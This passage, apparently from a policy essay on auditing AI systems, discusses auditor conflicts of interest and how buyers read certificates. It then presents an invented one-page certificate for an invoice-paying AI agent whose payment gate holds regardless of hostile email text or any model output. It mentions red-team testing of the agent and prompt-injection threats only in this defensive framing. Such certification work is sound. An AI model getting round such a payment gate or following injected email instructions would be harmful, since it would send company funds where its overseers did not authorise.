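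Supporters of auditing often point to accounting, where a scandal can destroy a firm. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. Scholl also mentions this case but adds that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms, and that an accountant for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000. A verifier's reputation gives customers some protection, but an Illinois-style ban on success fees and a public record of verdicts would be safer than relying on reputation.

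### How buyers read a certificate

There is little direct evidence about how buyers or the public interpret AI certificates. Desai warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement, and Scholl similarly fears a false sense of safety. Both concerns are plausible, but neither Desai nor Scholl gives survey or experimental results. Microsoft's Windows 2000 announcement shows that a headline can go well beyond a certificate's scope, but it doesn't show what customers believed.

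A simple trial could fill part of the gap. Researchers could give 100 purchasing managers the invoice agent's original one-sentence certificate and another 100 a fuller version, then ask both groups whether the certificate rules out duplicate payments, false invoices and leaked prices. If about half of the first group answered a question wrongly, a trial of this size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 20 percentage points. The trial would cost little compared with an audit, and the results could change how assessors write certificates.

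### The invoice agent's certificate, rewritten

According to the original certificate, the agent can pay only approved suppliers, up to €10,000 at a time. A fuller version can still fit on one page. The dates, version numbers and names of checks are invented.

**Payment-limit certificate no. 14, issued 1 December 2026**

| | |
|---|---|
| **Certified** | Every payment the payment gate sends to the bank goes to an account on the supplier list and is for no more than €10,000. The gate has no override. |
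| **Not certified** | That the agent is safe to use, or that the company owes the money it pays. |
| **Inside the boundary** | Payment gate version 1.4, the mailbox connection, the links between them, and any version of the language model. |
| **Outside the boundary** | The bank, the supplier list, and the company's staff and their own bank log-ins. |
| **Threats covered** | Hostile text in an email, and any output from the model, whatever its cause. |
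| **The certificate fails if any of these is false** | Only finance staff can change the supplier list (a script checks nightly). The agent has no other way to pay (IT searches for stored cards and passwords weekly). Nobody has tampered with the gate's server (IT reviews the entry log weekly). The bank reads amounts in the same currency and units as the gate (finance compares statements daily). |
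| **Losses that can happen while the certificate is true** | Duplicate payments. Many payments that add up to a large sum. Inflated invoices, or goods that never arrive. False messages that persuade staff to pay or to change the supplier list. Late payments. Leaked correspondence. |
| **Evidence** | The assessor read all of the gate's code and spent two weeks attacking the agent. Confidence that the certified claim holds under the conditions above: 99%. |
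| **Expires** | On 30 November 2027, or immediately if anyone changes the gate's code or settings, gives the agent a new tool or password, lets another person or program edit the supplier list, or finds that a listed condition is false. |
| **Who acts** | The IT manager stops all payments by the gate when the certificate expires. The finance director owns the losses listed above. |

The first row now covers "every payment the payment gate sends to the bank" instead of every payment the agent "triggers", so the claim clearly excludes payments a manager makes through her own log-in.

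Assumptions and exclusions have separate rows because the reader has to respond to them differently. If an assumption fails, the IT manager has to stop the payments, but if a listed loss occurs, the payments can continue while the finance director deals with it. The reasons and evidence for each exclusion belong in the company's longer record, where an auditor can examine them.

Changing the language model does not end the certificate, but the finance director should repeat her own tests for false summaries and duplicate payments before the company makes the change.
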